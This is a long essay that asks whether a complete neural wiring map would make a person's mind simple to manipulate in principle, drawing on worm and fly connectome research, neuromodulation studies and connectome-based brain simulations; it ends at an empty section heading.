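# Would a complete map of a brain's wiring make a mind simple to manipulate in principle?

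## The claim, and three kinds of difficulty

A connectome is a map of every neuron in a nervous system and every synapse, or connection, between them. Biologists have made such maps for a worm and for the fruit fly, and several laboratories are working towards one for the mouse. Suppose somebody one day has the connectome of a particular person. A reductionist, who believes a mind is nothing more than the workings of a brain, might argue that because the map determines how the mind works, making that person think or do some chosen thing is simple in principle, and only the engineering is hard.

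Whether this short argument supports such a large conclusion depends a good deal on what the map contains and what "simple in principle" means.

### What is on the map

A neuron is a cell that passes on electrical signals. Seung compares its shape to a tree's in the 2010 talk *I am my connectome*. Fine branches called dendrites collect signals from other cells, and a longer fibre called the axon, which also branches, carries the neuron's own signal away. Where two neurons touch, there may be a synapse. The sending side holds tiny bubbles of a chemical called a neurotransmitter and releases some of it when a signal arrives. The effect on the receiving neuron can be excitatory, making it more likely to send a signal of its own, or inhibitory, making it less likely. One neuron may have thousands of partners upstream and downstream. The whole relay ends at the neurons that make muscles contract,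 as Jain and Lichtman (2026) describe in *From Pixels to Minds*.

People use the word "connectome" for maps with very different levels of detail. The least detailed come from brain scanners. *Connectomes as constitutively epistemic objects* (Haueis and Slaby, 2017) explains how diffusion MRI estimates where bundles of nerve fibres run. The scanner measures the movement of water through small cubes of tissue, and the water moves mainly along the bundles because they hinder it from spreading in other directions. The method works on living people, but it cannot pick out a single axon, and it easily misses fibres that bend or cross inside one cube. For more detailed maps, researchers inject a virus that makes neurons glow and follow the glow from one region of a mouse's brain to another. Only electron microscopy shows synapses directly. Technicians cut the tissue into slices about a thousandth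 as thick as a hair, photograph each slice, and trace every branch from one image to the next.

In *Q&A with Sebastian Seung*, an interview by Szalavitz, Seung compares a connectome to the flight map at the back of an airline magazine, but with 100 billion cities and 10,000 flights out of each. In this comparison, a brain scan shows the busiest corridors between continents. The argument about manipulation depends on the individual connections, so "connectome" here means a map at the resolution of single synapses unless otherwise noted.

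Few animals have a complete wiring map. White and colleagues published the wiring of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986. The map of a fruit-fly larva's brain came much later, with 3,016 neurons and 548,000 synapses according to Live Science's *1st complete map of an insect's brain contains 3,016 neurons*. In October 2024 FlyWire, a consortium of biologists, computer scientists and proofreaders, published the brain of an adult female fly, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. That map left out the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. Two newer maps include it, and so run from the senses to the neurons that drive the muscles. The *Nature* paper *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* covers a female with about 160,000 neurons. Januszewski and Jain (2026) presented the male map in September, in *5 amazing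 visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*. It has more than 166,000 neurons of 11,691 types.

No mammal's brain is close to being completely mapped. Jain and Lichtman point out that the pieces of mouse brain that can now be mapped, about a cubic millimetre each, are far less than 1 percent of the whole, and that human samples of that size are a millionth of a brain. A newer method tags neurons with RNA barcodes and reads which barcodes meet at a synapse. According to Technology Networks' *RNA Barcoding Technique Maps Brain Circuits*, its inventors have used it on a little over 1,000 neurons in one mouse circuit and eventually hope to map the whole mouse brain. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports that the team behind the male fly map intends to map small fish next.

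### Complete in what respect?

The worm map of 1986 is the standard example of a finished connectome, but it is less complete than its reputation suggests. Haueis and Slaby describe how White and colleagues made it by combining sections from four different worms, choosing whichever gave the clearest pictures. White and colleagues ignored differences between worms, sorted the 302 neurons into 118 classes, and interpolated between images for some long axons. In 2011 Varshney and colleagues went back to the laboratory notebooks, found a large region for which no high-power images existed, and added or corrected more than 3,000 contacts. Specialists estimate that even the revised version is only about 90 percent complete. The biggest gaps involve electrical synapses, junctions through which current passes directly, because thin slicing tends to obscure them. It was also impossible to tell from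 the original diagram which synapses were excitatory and which were inhibitory.

For a would-be manipulator, the gaps are perhaps less serious than the mixing of four animals, because a diagram assembled from several worms is not the wiring of any one worm. Such a diagram suits a biologist who wants to know what nematodes have in common, but somebody who wants to steer one individual needs a recent map of that individual. How much individuals differ is still poorly known, even in flies. *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* (The New Indian Express) reports that researchers want many more connectomes before they say how much natural variation there is.

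The newest maps are also incomplete. The female brain-and-cord map lacks the lamina, the outermost processing layer of the fly's visual system, and so far only 18 percent of its detected synapses have identified cells on both sides.

Haueis and Slaby conclude from all this that a connectome cannot be completed at all, because scientists can choose a scale, a measuring signal and a set of simplifying assumptions in endless ways, and each choice brings its own standard of completeness. This is a persuasive account of how the research goes, but it seems to prove less against the manipulation claim. A manipulator only needs a map that includes whatever affects the behaviour he is after, not one that serves every scientific purpose, and the argument does not show that the list of such things is endless. Still, anyone who appeals to a "complete" map should specify what it includes. A map can include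 every neuron and every synapse and still leave out how strong each synapse is, how readily each neuron fires, and the chemical signals that travel outside synapses.

### "I am my connectome"

Seung makes the best-known case for the importance of wiring. He had his audience chant "I am my connectome", but he calls the claim a hypothesis that nobody has yet had the tools to test. In the interview with Szalavitz, he explains it as the idea that all of a person's characteristics, above all memories, are somehow encoded in the pattern of connections between neurons.

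Seung proposes testing the hypothesis by trying to read a memory out of a connectome. According to an old theory, the brain stores a long sequence of movements, such as a pianist playing a sonata, as a chain of synapses in which each group of neurons sets off the next, like falling dominoes. In a real connectome the chain would be badly tangled. If a computer could untangle it, the order of the neurons along the chain would predict the order in which they fire when the pianist recalls the piece. Birdsong is a simpler example of such a sequence. Success would be good evidence for the hypothesis as applied to this kind of memory, but it would be far from reading someone's character. Seung concedes that no one knows whether the connections behind a twenty-year-old memory last twenty years.

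He attributes passing thoughts and perceptions to neural activity, the signals running through the network from moment to moment, rather than to the connectome. He compares activity to the water in a stream and the connectome to the bed that guides it. His view therefore allows the same person to be asleep and, a few hours later, furious, with very nearly the same wiring. Over longer periods, experience changes synapses, as water reshapes a stream bed, so a connectome describes a brain at a particular time.

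A reductionist might hope to do without Seung's hypothesis and argue instead from supervenience, which nearly all physicalists accept. Supervenience means that two people who match in every physical respect must also match in every mental respect.

Supervenience is a weaker thesis than Seung's. On this thesis, the full physical state of a brain at a given moment fixes the mind, and that state includes the brain's chemistry, its current activity and the properties of its cells as well as its wiring. Imagine two people with identical connectomes but different levels of some hormone, and suppose one is consistently placid and the other consistently irritable. Seung's hypothesis would be false of them, because a personal characteristic differs while the wiring does not. Supervenience would be unaffected, because the two still differ physically. The inference does hold in the other direction.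 If wiring fixes a characteristic, so does the full physical state, because it includes the wiring. But one can accept supervenience and think connectomes nearly useless, so "the mind is just the brain" does not imply that the connectome determines the mind.

Supervenience means there can be no mental difference without a physical difference, but it also provides no method for working out which physical difference goes with which mental one.

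### From the map to the manipulation

Even if Seung's hypothesis is true, it is only about what a brain contains. To show that someone could use this information to make the brain's owner do something, the reductionist needs six claims, each of which depends on the ones before it.

1. The wiring fixes the activity. Given the map and whatever arrives through the senses, the neurons can behave in only one way, or near enough.
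2. A wished-for thought or action picks out a state of neurons. "Get her to sign the letter" has to translate into some pattern of firing, or some family of patterns.
3. Some input reaches that state, starting from the state the brain is actually in.
4. The manipulator can find that input.
5. The manipulator can allow for the agent's reactions, including those of an agent who notices that something is going on.
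6. The manipulator can deliver the input to the right cells at the right time.

A person could reasonably believe some of these and not others. The idea that wiring fixes activity has the oldest support in the field. White and colleagues wrote in the worm paper that a nervous system's functional properties are "largely determined" by the characteristics of its neurons and the pattern of connections between them. Haueis and Slaby call this the fundamental presupposition of connectomics. It is qualified by "largely", and it counts the characteristics of the neurons alongside the wiring. Jain and Lichtman, who have spent years making these maps, write that a purely structural map, however detailed, is an incomplete picture of brain function.

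Seung suspects that one could read a person's thoughts by measuring the activity of every neuron, provided one also had a "dictionary" from patterns of activity to thoughts. The connectome includes neither the activity nor the dictionary, and he adds that the code differs from person to person. In his book he suggests compiling the dictionary by recording responses to a huge number of stimuli. Derman, in *My own private I dunno*, quotes the passage and wonders what entry Aristotle's dictionary could have had for Newton's laws. A manipulator who wants his subject to do something quite new would have to answer that question.

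All of this is about reading a brain. Seung says little about steering one, and what he does say is doubtful. He says in Scientific American's *The Age of Connectome* that he does not expect there will ever be a pill that simply changes a person's behaviour, though there might be one that helps people change themselves.

### What "in principle" leaves out

Somebody who calls a task possible in principle is setting certain obstacles aside, and people differ over which. Three kinds matter for the manipulator.

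Engineering difficulty is the work of obtaining the map and building instruments that can read and change neurons. That work is enormous at present. For the female brain-and-cord map, 155 proofreaders worked about 38.6 person-years to correct the computer's tracing. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would take about 24 million person-years, using Seung's figure of 100 billion neurons. But rates improve, and Jain and Lichtman note that the first worm connectome took a decade, while a later effort finished eight in two years. In Scientific American, Seung guessed that a human connectome was about 40 years away if computing power is the only limit, and he thought simulating the brain afterwards would be a lot harder than people suppose. The reductionist can accept all these numbers, since he has already said that the engineering is hard.

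Computational difficulty is the number of steps needed to work out an intervention from the map, however good the instruments. Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* describes the neuroscientist Christof Koch's rough estimate of how the time needed to analyse all the interactions in a system grows with the number of parts. For the visual cortex, which he takes to have 2 million neurons, the analysis would take about 10 million years, even with computers improving at their historical pace. The figure deserves little weight because it assumes that every interaction must be analysed, and a manipulator who can safely ignore most of them has a much smaller job. It does show that someone with a complete map could still need a very long calculation to work out how to use it.

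A difficulty is logical if it would remain even with a complete map, perfect instruments and unlimited computation. It need not involve a contradiction. If the same wiring is compatible with two different courses of activity, the manipulator cannot compute from the wiring alone which will occur, and needs more facts. A logical difficulty also arises if no input leads from the brain's present state to the desired one, or if the description of the desired action does not correspond to any definite set of states.

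The six claims mostly divide along these lines. Delivering the input is an engineering problem. Finding it is a computational problem, because with a faithful model and unlimited time one could try every input on the model and keep one that works. Whether the first three claims hold depends on logical difficulty, and allowing for the agent's reactions seems to involve both logical and computational difficulty. "Simple in logic and hard only in engineering" is therefore a stronger claim than it sounds. Its defender has to show that there is no logical obstacle and also that the computation is manageable, a separate requirement that the phrase leaves out.

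### A lock with nothing hidden

A combination lock makes it easier to see what can go wrong, because it doesn't raise the question of a soul. Suppose an electronic lock opens to a single thirty-digit code, and its whole mechanism is public. Its memory contains only the result of putting the code through a scrambling function, not the code itself. The lock puts each attempt through the same function and opens if the results match.

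Being able to imagine a manipulator at work without contradiction is very weak evidence that the manipulation would succeed. We can also imagine without contradiction that a lock opens to a code of thirty sevens, but the same is true of every other code, and only one of them opens the lock.

The lock's mechanism determines which code is correct, whether or not anyone knows it. The correct code could not be different unless something in the mechanism were different. Supervenience supports only the same kind of claim for the reductionist, that a mind could not be different unless something physical were different.

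Whether someone can derive the lock's code depends on which map they have. The manufacturer's circuit diagram is the same for every lock of that model, but different locks have different codes, so nobody could derive the code from the diagram alone. Someone who also had the contents of the lock's memory could find the code by scrambling each possible code in turn until the result matched the scrambled code in memory. Whether a connectome is more like the diagram alone or the diagram with the memory filled in is an open empirical question.

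Another difficulty is how long the derivation takes. A thirty-digit code has 10³⁰ possibilities. At a billion attempts a second, trying them all would take more than 30 trillion years, over two thousand times the age of the universe. Nobody knows a decisive shortcut for a well-made scrambling function, although nobody has proved that none exists. A four-digit code has only 10,000 possibilities, so the same search would finish almost instantly. The logic and the recipe are the same in both cases, and the recipe fits in a sentence. Nothing about the longer lock is secret or undetermined, and pressing the keys is easy.

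A brain may well be easier to manipulate than the lock is to open. Evolution did not design brains to keep a code safe, and a great many inputs might produce the same action, in which case the manipulator needs to find only one of them. The lock example shows that full knowledge of a mechanism does not by itself make it quick to derive an input that works, but it does not show that the derivation would be long for a brain.

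In a newspaper column, David Brooks doubted that anyone could look at a map of brain activity and predict a mind's hopes and reactions from it. The neuroscientist John Kubie replies in *Will we ever understand the mind* by asking the reader to imagine building a robot that behaves in all the ways Brooks has in mind, then handing it to an engineer to work out how it does so. Kubie argues that if people could build such a robot, surely somebody could take it apart and understand it. That is a fair reply to the idea that minds cannot be explained, but a weaker reply to doubts about how hard the work would be, because the person who built a lock with a thirty-digit code cannot recover a forgotten code from it any faster than a stranger can. *Reconstructing a brain* (Freethought Blogs, 2015) quotes a team that met a similar difficulty after fully reconstructing a tiny volume of brain tissue. The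 team reported that a more complete description had not necessarily made the system easier to understand, and took this as a challenge to the notion that only a lack of data prevents understanding.

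## What the same wiring leaves undecided

The reductionist's first claim is that the wiring determines the activity. A circuit of three neurons shows how this could be false. Neurons A and B each have a synapse onto neuron C and deliver one unit of input to it when they fire. C fires if its total input reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 1, C fires when either A or B fires, but if it is 2, C fires only when A and B fire together. The wiring diagram is the same in both cases, with one arrow from A to C and another from B to C.

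Suppose a manipulator wants C to fire and can reach only A and B. Switching on A alone works if the threshold is 1, but if the threshold is 2, B must also be active. Switching on both works at either threshold if both synapses are excitatory, but a bare diagram shows neither the threshold nor whether a synapse is excitatory or inhibitory. If the synapse from B is inhibitory and takes away one unit, and the threshold is 1, then A alone makes C fire but A and B together don't. The same diagram describes all three circuits, and no single choice of inputs makes C fire in all of them.

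The map lacks the facts he needs, so more computation would not help him. He could find out which of the three circuits he had by running two short experiments, switching on A alone and then A and B together, and watching C each time. The diagram alone therefore cannot settle the question, even in principle, but somebody who can also test the cells could settle it fairly easily. Real nervous systems have many more unknowns, and those unknowns interact.

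### What a wiring diagram omits

We can sometimes guess whether a synapse is excitatory or inhibitory from the neurotransmitter that the sending neuron makes, but the guess is unreliable when the neuron releases more than one. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give several mammalian examples in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, including a cell type in the retina that releases both GABA, which is usually inhibitory, and acetylcholine, which is often excitatory. They also describe a pair of worm neurons in which the first has the machinery to inhibit the second but instead excites it through another chemical.

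The strength of a connection is no easier to read from a wiring diagram. In *Connectomes*, a review published in September, Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) warn that the number of synapses between two neurons does not translate directly into how strongly one affects the other. For example, the worm backs away from a light touch on the head. The sensory neurons responsible make 58 synapses, but only two, both electrical, form the key link to the neuron that the response depends on. Biologists found the essential neurons by killing cells with a laser and seeing which worms stopped responding. The diagram helped them decide where to look, but they could not have identified the two important synapses by counting.

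A wiring diagram also leaves out the properties of the cells themselves. A neuron's firing threshold and the speed of its reactions depend on its ion channels, the pores in its membrane that let current through. In one experiment, physiologists took two crab neurons that have no synapse between them in the animal and joined them through a computer, which injected into each cell the current that an inhibitory synapse from the other would have produced. The two cells began to fire alternately. The physiologists then varied either the strength of the artificial synapses or the size of one current in the cell membrane. Either change greatly altered the length of the cycle without changing the wiring, so the diagram alone is not enough to predict the rhythm of even two neurons.

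Electrical synapses, which many maps record poorly, can oppose the effects of chemical ones. A worm neuron called ADL responds to a pheromone, a chemical that other worms give off. Its chemical synapses drive the worm to avoid the pheromone, while its electrical synapses promote gathering with other worms. Which effect is stronger depends on the circumstances. A manipulator who could switch on ADL at will, and whose map showed both kinds of synapse, still could not tell from the map whether the worm would approach or retreat.

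The other things a wiring map omits change with time. Plasticity, the strengthening and weakening of synapses with use, can begin quickly. Neuromodulators alter how cells and synapses respond, and some signals spread through the fluid around neurons without a synapse. Current activity also matters. In the example with a threshold of 2, the effect of switching on A depends on B's activity. Kyllmann and Keesey add non-neuronal cells, such as the star-shaped astrocytes that regulate transmission at synapses. They regard connectomes as necessary but not sufficient for understanding a nervous system.

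### One circuit, several rhythms

The best place to see neuromodulation is the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of 26 to 30 neurons that drives the muscles of two stomach regions in crabs and lobsters. As *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits* describes, it produces a fast rhythm that repeats about once a second and a slower one, used for grinding food, that repeats every 5 to 15 seconds. Eve Marder and other physiologists have studied it for decades and know its connections and the activity of its cells in unusual detail.

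The neurons that produce the fast rhythm and those that produce the slow one are heavily interconnected, and many fire in time with the fast rhythm on some occasions and the slow one on others. Which rhythm they follow depends in large part on their chemical surroundings. Modulators can alter every neuron and synapse in the ganglion. Some synapses that are visible under a microscope have no measurable effect until a particular modulator arrives. Modulators can also make a steadily firing neuron fire in bursts, and they can start or stop a whole rhythm. Dopamine alone, according to the review *Dopamine*, affects every aspect of the fast circuit, including several membrane currents, the strength of synapses and the place on the axon where signals begin.

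The ganglion's wiring diagram is best thought of as a set of possible circuits, with the chemistry determining which of them operates. This makes manipulation harder than in the three-neuron example. C's threshold was unknown but fixed, so the manipulator could have measured it once, whereas the corresponding quantities in the crab change over seconds, minutes or hours.

Marder's group also found, in a simulation of five neurons, that there can be several ways to produce the same change. Two of the neurons kept up a fast rhythm, two a slow one, and the fifth sat between them. Weakening the electrical synapses could switch the middle neuron from one rhythm to the other, and so could weakening the chemical synapses onto it or those within the fast and slow pairs. This is degeneracy, in which different underlying parameters give the same behaviour. It partly helps a manipulator, who needs only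 one method that works. But he can't work out the synaptic strengths just by seeing the middle neuron keep time with the fast pair, and the effect of his next intervention may depend on them.

Fyon, Franci and colleagues (2026), in *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators*, put the general problem in a form that separates the wiring from the rest. They write the behaviour of each neuron *i* as

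ẋᵢ = f(xᵢ, θᵢ) + Σⱼ h(xⱼ, xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the state of neuron *i*, including its voltage, and ẋᵢ is how fast that state is changing. The function f describes what the neuron does on its own, given its properties θᵢ, such as how many ion channels of each type it has. The function h describes how another neuron *j* affects it, and the sum runs over every *j* that connects to *i*. A connectome lists the *j*s for each neuron, but it gives at best a rough idea of h and very little information about θ, which for neuron C includes the threshold.

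Fyon and colleagues then simulated a simple four-legged animal that switches from a gallop to a trot with no change in its connections. A separate group of neurons encodes each gait and inhibits the motor neurons for the legs. When the gallop group fires in bursts and the trot group fires steadily, the bursts make the animal gallop. A modulator that swaps the two groups' firing patterns makes it trot. The switch worked in 200 versions of the network whose channel properties differed by up to a factor of five.

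It worked because the controller adjusted each neuron according to that neuron's current properties. Applying the same adjustment to every neuron is unreliable, since neurons that behave alike when left alone can respond quite differently to it. But this was a simulation, and the controller had access to every quantity it needed. The simulation is also evidence that wiring constrains behaviour, ruling out some patterns of activity while leaving several others open. When Fyon and colleagues used a single neuron for each gait instead of a pair, the network produced no stable gait.

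### Stimulating a worm one neuron at a time

Examples from small circuits cannot show how much of a whole brain's activity its wiring leaves undecided. Randi and colleagues came closer than anyone had before to measuring this, using worms of the species whose connectome is the best established of any animal's. They bred the worms so that light could activate any chosen neuron and every neuron glowed more brightly as its calcium level rose, a sign of activity. They aimed a brief pulse of light at one neuron in the head, recorded the responses of the others, and moved on to another neuron 30 seconds later. They did this in 113 worms, for up to 40 minutes each.

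The recordings covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these, or 6 percent, activating the first neuron changed the activity of the second reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. Randi and colleagues call such pairs functionally connected. Some of the other 94 percent may also influence each other, because many pairs passed neither that test nor a separate test for the absence of a connection. A functional connection may also be indirect, with the signal travelling through other neurons.

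Randi and colleagues built a computer model from the worm's connectome to see what one would expect from the wiring. They took the strengths of connections from the anatomical data, used each neuron's gene expression to estimate whether connections were excitatory or inhibitory, and made common assumptions about timing. Signals in the model could take every path through the network, so its predictions could be compared with the measurements.

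Pairs of neurons for which the model predicted a large response tended to show larger responses, and neurons with a direct synapse between them were more likely to be functionally connected than neurons several steps apart. But across all pairs, the model scored below 0 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, which is worse than guessing the average response every time. Many pairs with a direct synapse showed no functional connection, and some pairs showed strong responses where the model predicted almost none.

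Randi and colleagues tested whether the model fitted poorly only because its connections had the wrong strengths and signs. They had a computer choose the strengths and signs that best fitted the measurements, allowing only connections in the wiring diagram. The fit improved but was still poor. At least some of the mismatch therefore seems to come from what the diagram leaves out, though the fitting relied on simplifying assumptions of its own.

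One possible explanation for the mismatch was signalling outside synapses. Neurons can release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with a matching receptor. Randi and colleagues repeated the measurements in 18 worms with a mutation in a gene called *unc-31*, which disrupts this kind of release. If these signals contributed to the mismatch, measurements from the mutants should match the anatomy better than those from normal worms. They did, although the match was still poor. The mutants also had a smaller proportion of functional connections.

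The neuron RID gives a more direct demonstration. It has only a few weak outgoing synapses, and the model predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it. All three responded strongly in worms without the mutation, but responded less or not at all in the mutants. A search of the whole data set found 53 more candidate pairs of neurons that were functionally connected in ordinary worms and clearly unconnected in mutants. Some of the signals arrived in under a second, which is surprising because biologists had mostly associated this kind of communication with slow changes of mood or state.

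The worms were awake but immobilised, so the results may not hold for a worm that is crawling or feeding. The added genes also made them sluggish, and when free to move they crawled at less than a seventh of the usual speed. The map combines results from many individuals, and even within a pair the response varied in size, timing and sometimes sign from one trial to the next.

Because the experiment stimulated neurons one at a time, it also could not detect a neuron that needs two inputs at once. If C had a threshold of 2, activating A alone would leave it silent, and so would activating B alone. This may explain why some pairs have a synapse but no functional connection. Randi and colleagues say that future work should stimulate several neurons together.

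The evidence is still against the claim that the worm's wiring by itself determines its activity. The model's assumptions may explain part of the mismatch, but the results for RID do not depend on the model. Randi and colleagues' measured map also predicted the spontaneous activity of other immobilised worms better than either the synapse counts or the model did. It is less clear how far the finding applies to larger animals. Mammals have neuropeptides too, but a worm's head is tiny, and in a bigger brain drifting signals might be slower, weaker or more local.

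### A second map, of signals without wires

If neuropeptides are a problem for the wiring diagram, a reductionist might sensibly propose mapping them too. Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) drafted such a map in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*. They combined laboratory tests of which peptides activate which receptors with data on which neurons make each peptide and receptor. This gave them 92 working combinations of peptide and receptor genes. They drew a connection wherever one neuron makes a peptide and another neuron within the peptide's reach makes its receptor.

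The peptide network is far denser than the wiring. Synapses make up 2.5 percent of all possible connections, while peptides make up 34 percent even if they travel only between neurons whose fibres run in the same bundle, and 44 percent if they can cross a whole region of the body, such as the head. Only 1,522 pairs of neurons are joined by both chemical synapses and peptides, about one in twenty of the pairs that peptides join. One type of neuron, CAN, has no chemical synapses but has strong peptide links in both directions with the rest of the nervous system.

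The researchers inferred these possible channels from gene activity, so a connection on this map is weaker evidence of influence than a response in the experiments of Randi and colleagues. The map also cannot show when a neuron releases its peptides or how much is in the fluid at a given moment. Still, it suggests that much of what the connectome leaves out can be studied systematically. Diao, Elliott and colleagues (2017), in *Neuromodulatory connectivity defines the structure of a behavioral neural network*, did something similar for the sequence of movements that a fruit fly pupa makes as it moults. They traced the neurons on which the controlling hormones act and found that these neurons form a layered network.

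### The student and the teacher

Adding everything to the map could be hopeless if every neuron needed its own set of measurements. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, offer a theory of how much must be added.

They work with pairs of artificial networks. The "teacher" stands for a real brain whose activity a scientist would like to predict. The "student" is the scientist's model. It has the same connections as the teacher, but the properties of its individual cells differ, chiefly their gains and biases. A cell's gain is how steeply its output rises as its input increases. Its bias is a constant added to the input, and it works much like a threshold. For example, giving neuron C a bias of −1 has the same effect as raising its threshold from 1 to 2. The computer adjusts the student's gains and biases until the student's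 behaviour matches whatever the scientist could observe of the teacher.

A scientist who knows only a network's wiring and its task can be misled by a model that matches both. The full paper, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, reports that students with the right connections often performed the task with different internal activity. This is the and/or problem on a larger scale, and it is worse in one respect, because the mismatch in activity doesn't show up in the student's performance.

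But the ambiguity shrinks quickly once some neurons are recorded. When Beiran and Litwin-Kumar also made the student match the activity of a small sample of the teacher's neurons, it predicted the activity of the unrecorded neurons well above chance. The number of neurons that have to be recorded depends on the dimensionality of the activity, which is the number of independent patterns needed to describe what the neurons do together. If a thousand neurons rise and fall in unison, each by its own amount, their activity has one dimension. Adding more neurons to the network therefore does not by itself increase the number that have to be recorded. Researchers can also use the theory to identify which neurons are the most informative.

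Beiran and Litwin-Kumar tested the method on teachers whose connections came from two real circuits, one that controls movement in the fly larva and one that tracks the direction of an adult fly's head. Without the connectome, the student failed to predict the activity of the unrecorded neurons. That result and successful predictions from fly wiring, such as those in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024), are about the best evidence available that wiring is useful. The theory has not shown that a few recordings would be enough for a living brain, because the teachers were artificial networks with no drifting peptides or changing synapses.

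Someone manipulating a brain also needs to predict what its neurons will do when he interferes, not just what they do when left alone. Suppose A and B always fire together in the recordings. C then fires whenever they do, whether its threshold is 1 or 2, so a model with the wrong threshold fits the recordings perfectly. But that model will wrongly predict whether C fires when someone activates A alone.

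Marder met a real case of this while working with Judith Eisen on three types of neuron in the lobster's stomatogastric ganglion. In *Understanding Brains*, she recalls realising "to our horror" that nine different circuits were consistent with their recordings. They found the right one by using light to inactivate neurons, singly or in pairs, and seeing what changed. The unknown in this case was the wiring itself, and there were few enough cells that they could try the necessary combinations. Marder writes that even in those early days it was clear that a connectivity diagram was indispensable for understanding how a circuit behaves, and she doesn't use the episode to argue against connectomes.

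### Widening the map

The reductionist can respond to all these findings by adding whatever was missing to the map. If thresholds matter, the map should include them, along with the ion channels and receptors of each cell, the sign and strength of each synapse, the concentration of every peptide, and each neuron's current activity. For A, B and C, a few extra numbers are enough to identify the circuit.

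This reply partly works. Everything on the list is physical, so the failures of wiring diagrams aren't evidence for a non-physical mind and don't count against supervenience. The reply also turns C's threshold from a logical problem into an engineering one, because the map now includes the threshold by definition and someone only has to measure it. If the map includes everything physical that affects what the neurons do next, the first claim is true or very nearly so, apart from any role chance plays in the physics.

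A map that includes all of this describes the full physical state of the brain, so the claim is no longer about connectomes. The placid and irritable pair with identical wiring would refute Seung's hypothesis but not the widened version, because the map would include their difference in hormones. The reductionist can also no longer cite the worm and the fly as examples of finished maps, because nobody has recorded the full physical state of either.

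The wider map also goes out of date much faster, because modulator levels can change within minutes and neural activity within a fraction of a second. A manipulator who depends on them has to keep measuring them in the living brain for as long as he wants to control it, which electron microscopy cannot do because it works only on sliced tissue.

A more modest version of the reply is that wiring plus a manageable list of other measurements is enough to predict a given behaviour. I think this version deserves more attention than either extreme. Unlike the widened claim, it could turn out to be false. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar give some reason to hope that the list is short for circuits with simple activity. For the worm, it would have to include at least some of the peptides. Nobody knows how long it would be for a person deciding whether to sign a letter.

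## How well simulations built from wiring predict behaviour

If wiring and a few other facts are enough to predict what a circuit will do, a model built from them should behave like the animal. Several groups have now built such models of the fly. The models do much better than the worm experiments might suggest, and they are the reductionist's best evidence for the first claim.

### Turning a diagram into a running model

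Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons from FlyWire's map of the female fly brain. Each is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, about the simplest description of a neuron that still produces spikes, the brief electrical pulses that most neurons use to signal. Two quantities describe the unit at any moment. One is v, the voltage across the cell's membrane, and the other is g, the input arriving through its synapses. They change as follows:

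T dv/dt = (V₀ − v) + g

τ dg/dt = −g

The leak term (V₀ − v) pulls the voltage v back towards its resting value V₀, which is −52 millivolts, at a rate set by T, which is 20 milliseconds. The input g raises or lowers the voltage, and the second equation makes each input fade at a rate set by τ, which is 5 milliseconds. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires a spike, then its voltage drops back to −52 millivolts and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds.

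The connectome comes in when a neuron fires. After a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, the g of each neuron downstream jumps by

s × n × 0.275 millivolts

where n is the number of synapses between the two neurons on the map, and s is +1 if the sending neuron is excitatory and −1 if it is inhibitory. The sign comes from software that predicts a neuron's transmitter from the look of its synapses in the microscope images.

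A single spike must pass through about 160 synapses to raise the next neuron's voltage from rest to its firing threshold, 7 millivolts higher. Only 26 would be needed if the input didn't fade before the voltage fully responded. A connection of 50 synapses has no visible effect unless several spikes arrive close together or other neurons add input.

Shiu and colleagues used assumptions to fill in the unknowns that made neurons A, B and C unpredictable. In their model, every neuron has the same threshold, every synapse has the same strength, and every neuron is silent until something drives it. The model leaves out electrical synapses, peptides, hunger and fear. Most of its numbers came from earlier recordings and models of fly neurons. Shiu and colleagues set only one themselves, the 0.275 millivolts, which they chose so that firing the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second would bring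 the main feeding motor neuron to about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

### Feeding and grooming

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the feeding tube, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the tube's largest segment. Shiu and colleagues took 106 types of neuron from the feeding region, switched each one on in the model, and checked whether MN9 fired. Then they used light to switch on the same types in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would lift the proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did.

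Experiments agreed with 91 percent of the 164 testable predictions, which included others about feeding and some about grooming. This figure makes the model look a little better than it is, because most neurons have nothing to do with the proboscis. A model that always answered "no" would have been right about 92 of the 106 types in that screen. Without the screen, the figure is 84 percent, which is probably fairer.

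Some individual predictions are more impressive than the totals. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. In the model, only the first group activated that neuron robustly, though anyone counting synapses would expect both to do so. Imaging in living flies gave the same result as the model. The likely reason, which nobody has yet tested in a fly, is that the second group also excites three inhibitory neurons that cancel its effect. The model also correctly predicted that a class of taste neurons that biologists had linked with attraction would suppress feeding, except when the sugar was strong.

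The model's accuracy depended heavily on the wiring. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection weights, sugar made MN9 fire in only 1 of 100 simulations. The exact synaptic strength mattered less, since accuracy stayed at 85 percent or above when they raised or lowered it by 30 percent. Whether synapses were treated as excitatory or inhibitory mattered a great deal. Glutamate can be either in flies, and the model treats it as inhibitory. When it was treated as excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the screen's false alarm rate rose from 1 to 16 percent.

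Two of the errors have plausible explanations. A neuron called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis but does nothing in the model. Phantom is inhibitory and connects strongly to another inhibitory neuron, so in the animal it may work by stopping that neuron from inhibiting others. This can't happen in the model, where every neuron starts out silent and so inhibits nothing. Another neuron, Usnea, matters for feeding in the fly but not in the model, and a genetic test suggests that it depends on neuropeptides.

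### Adding a task

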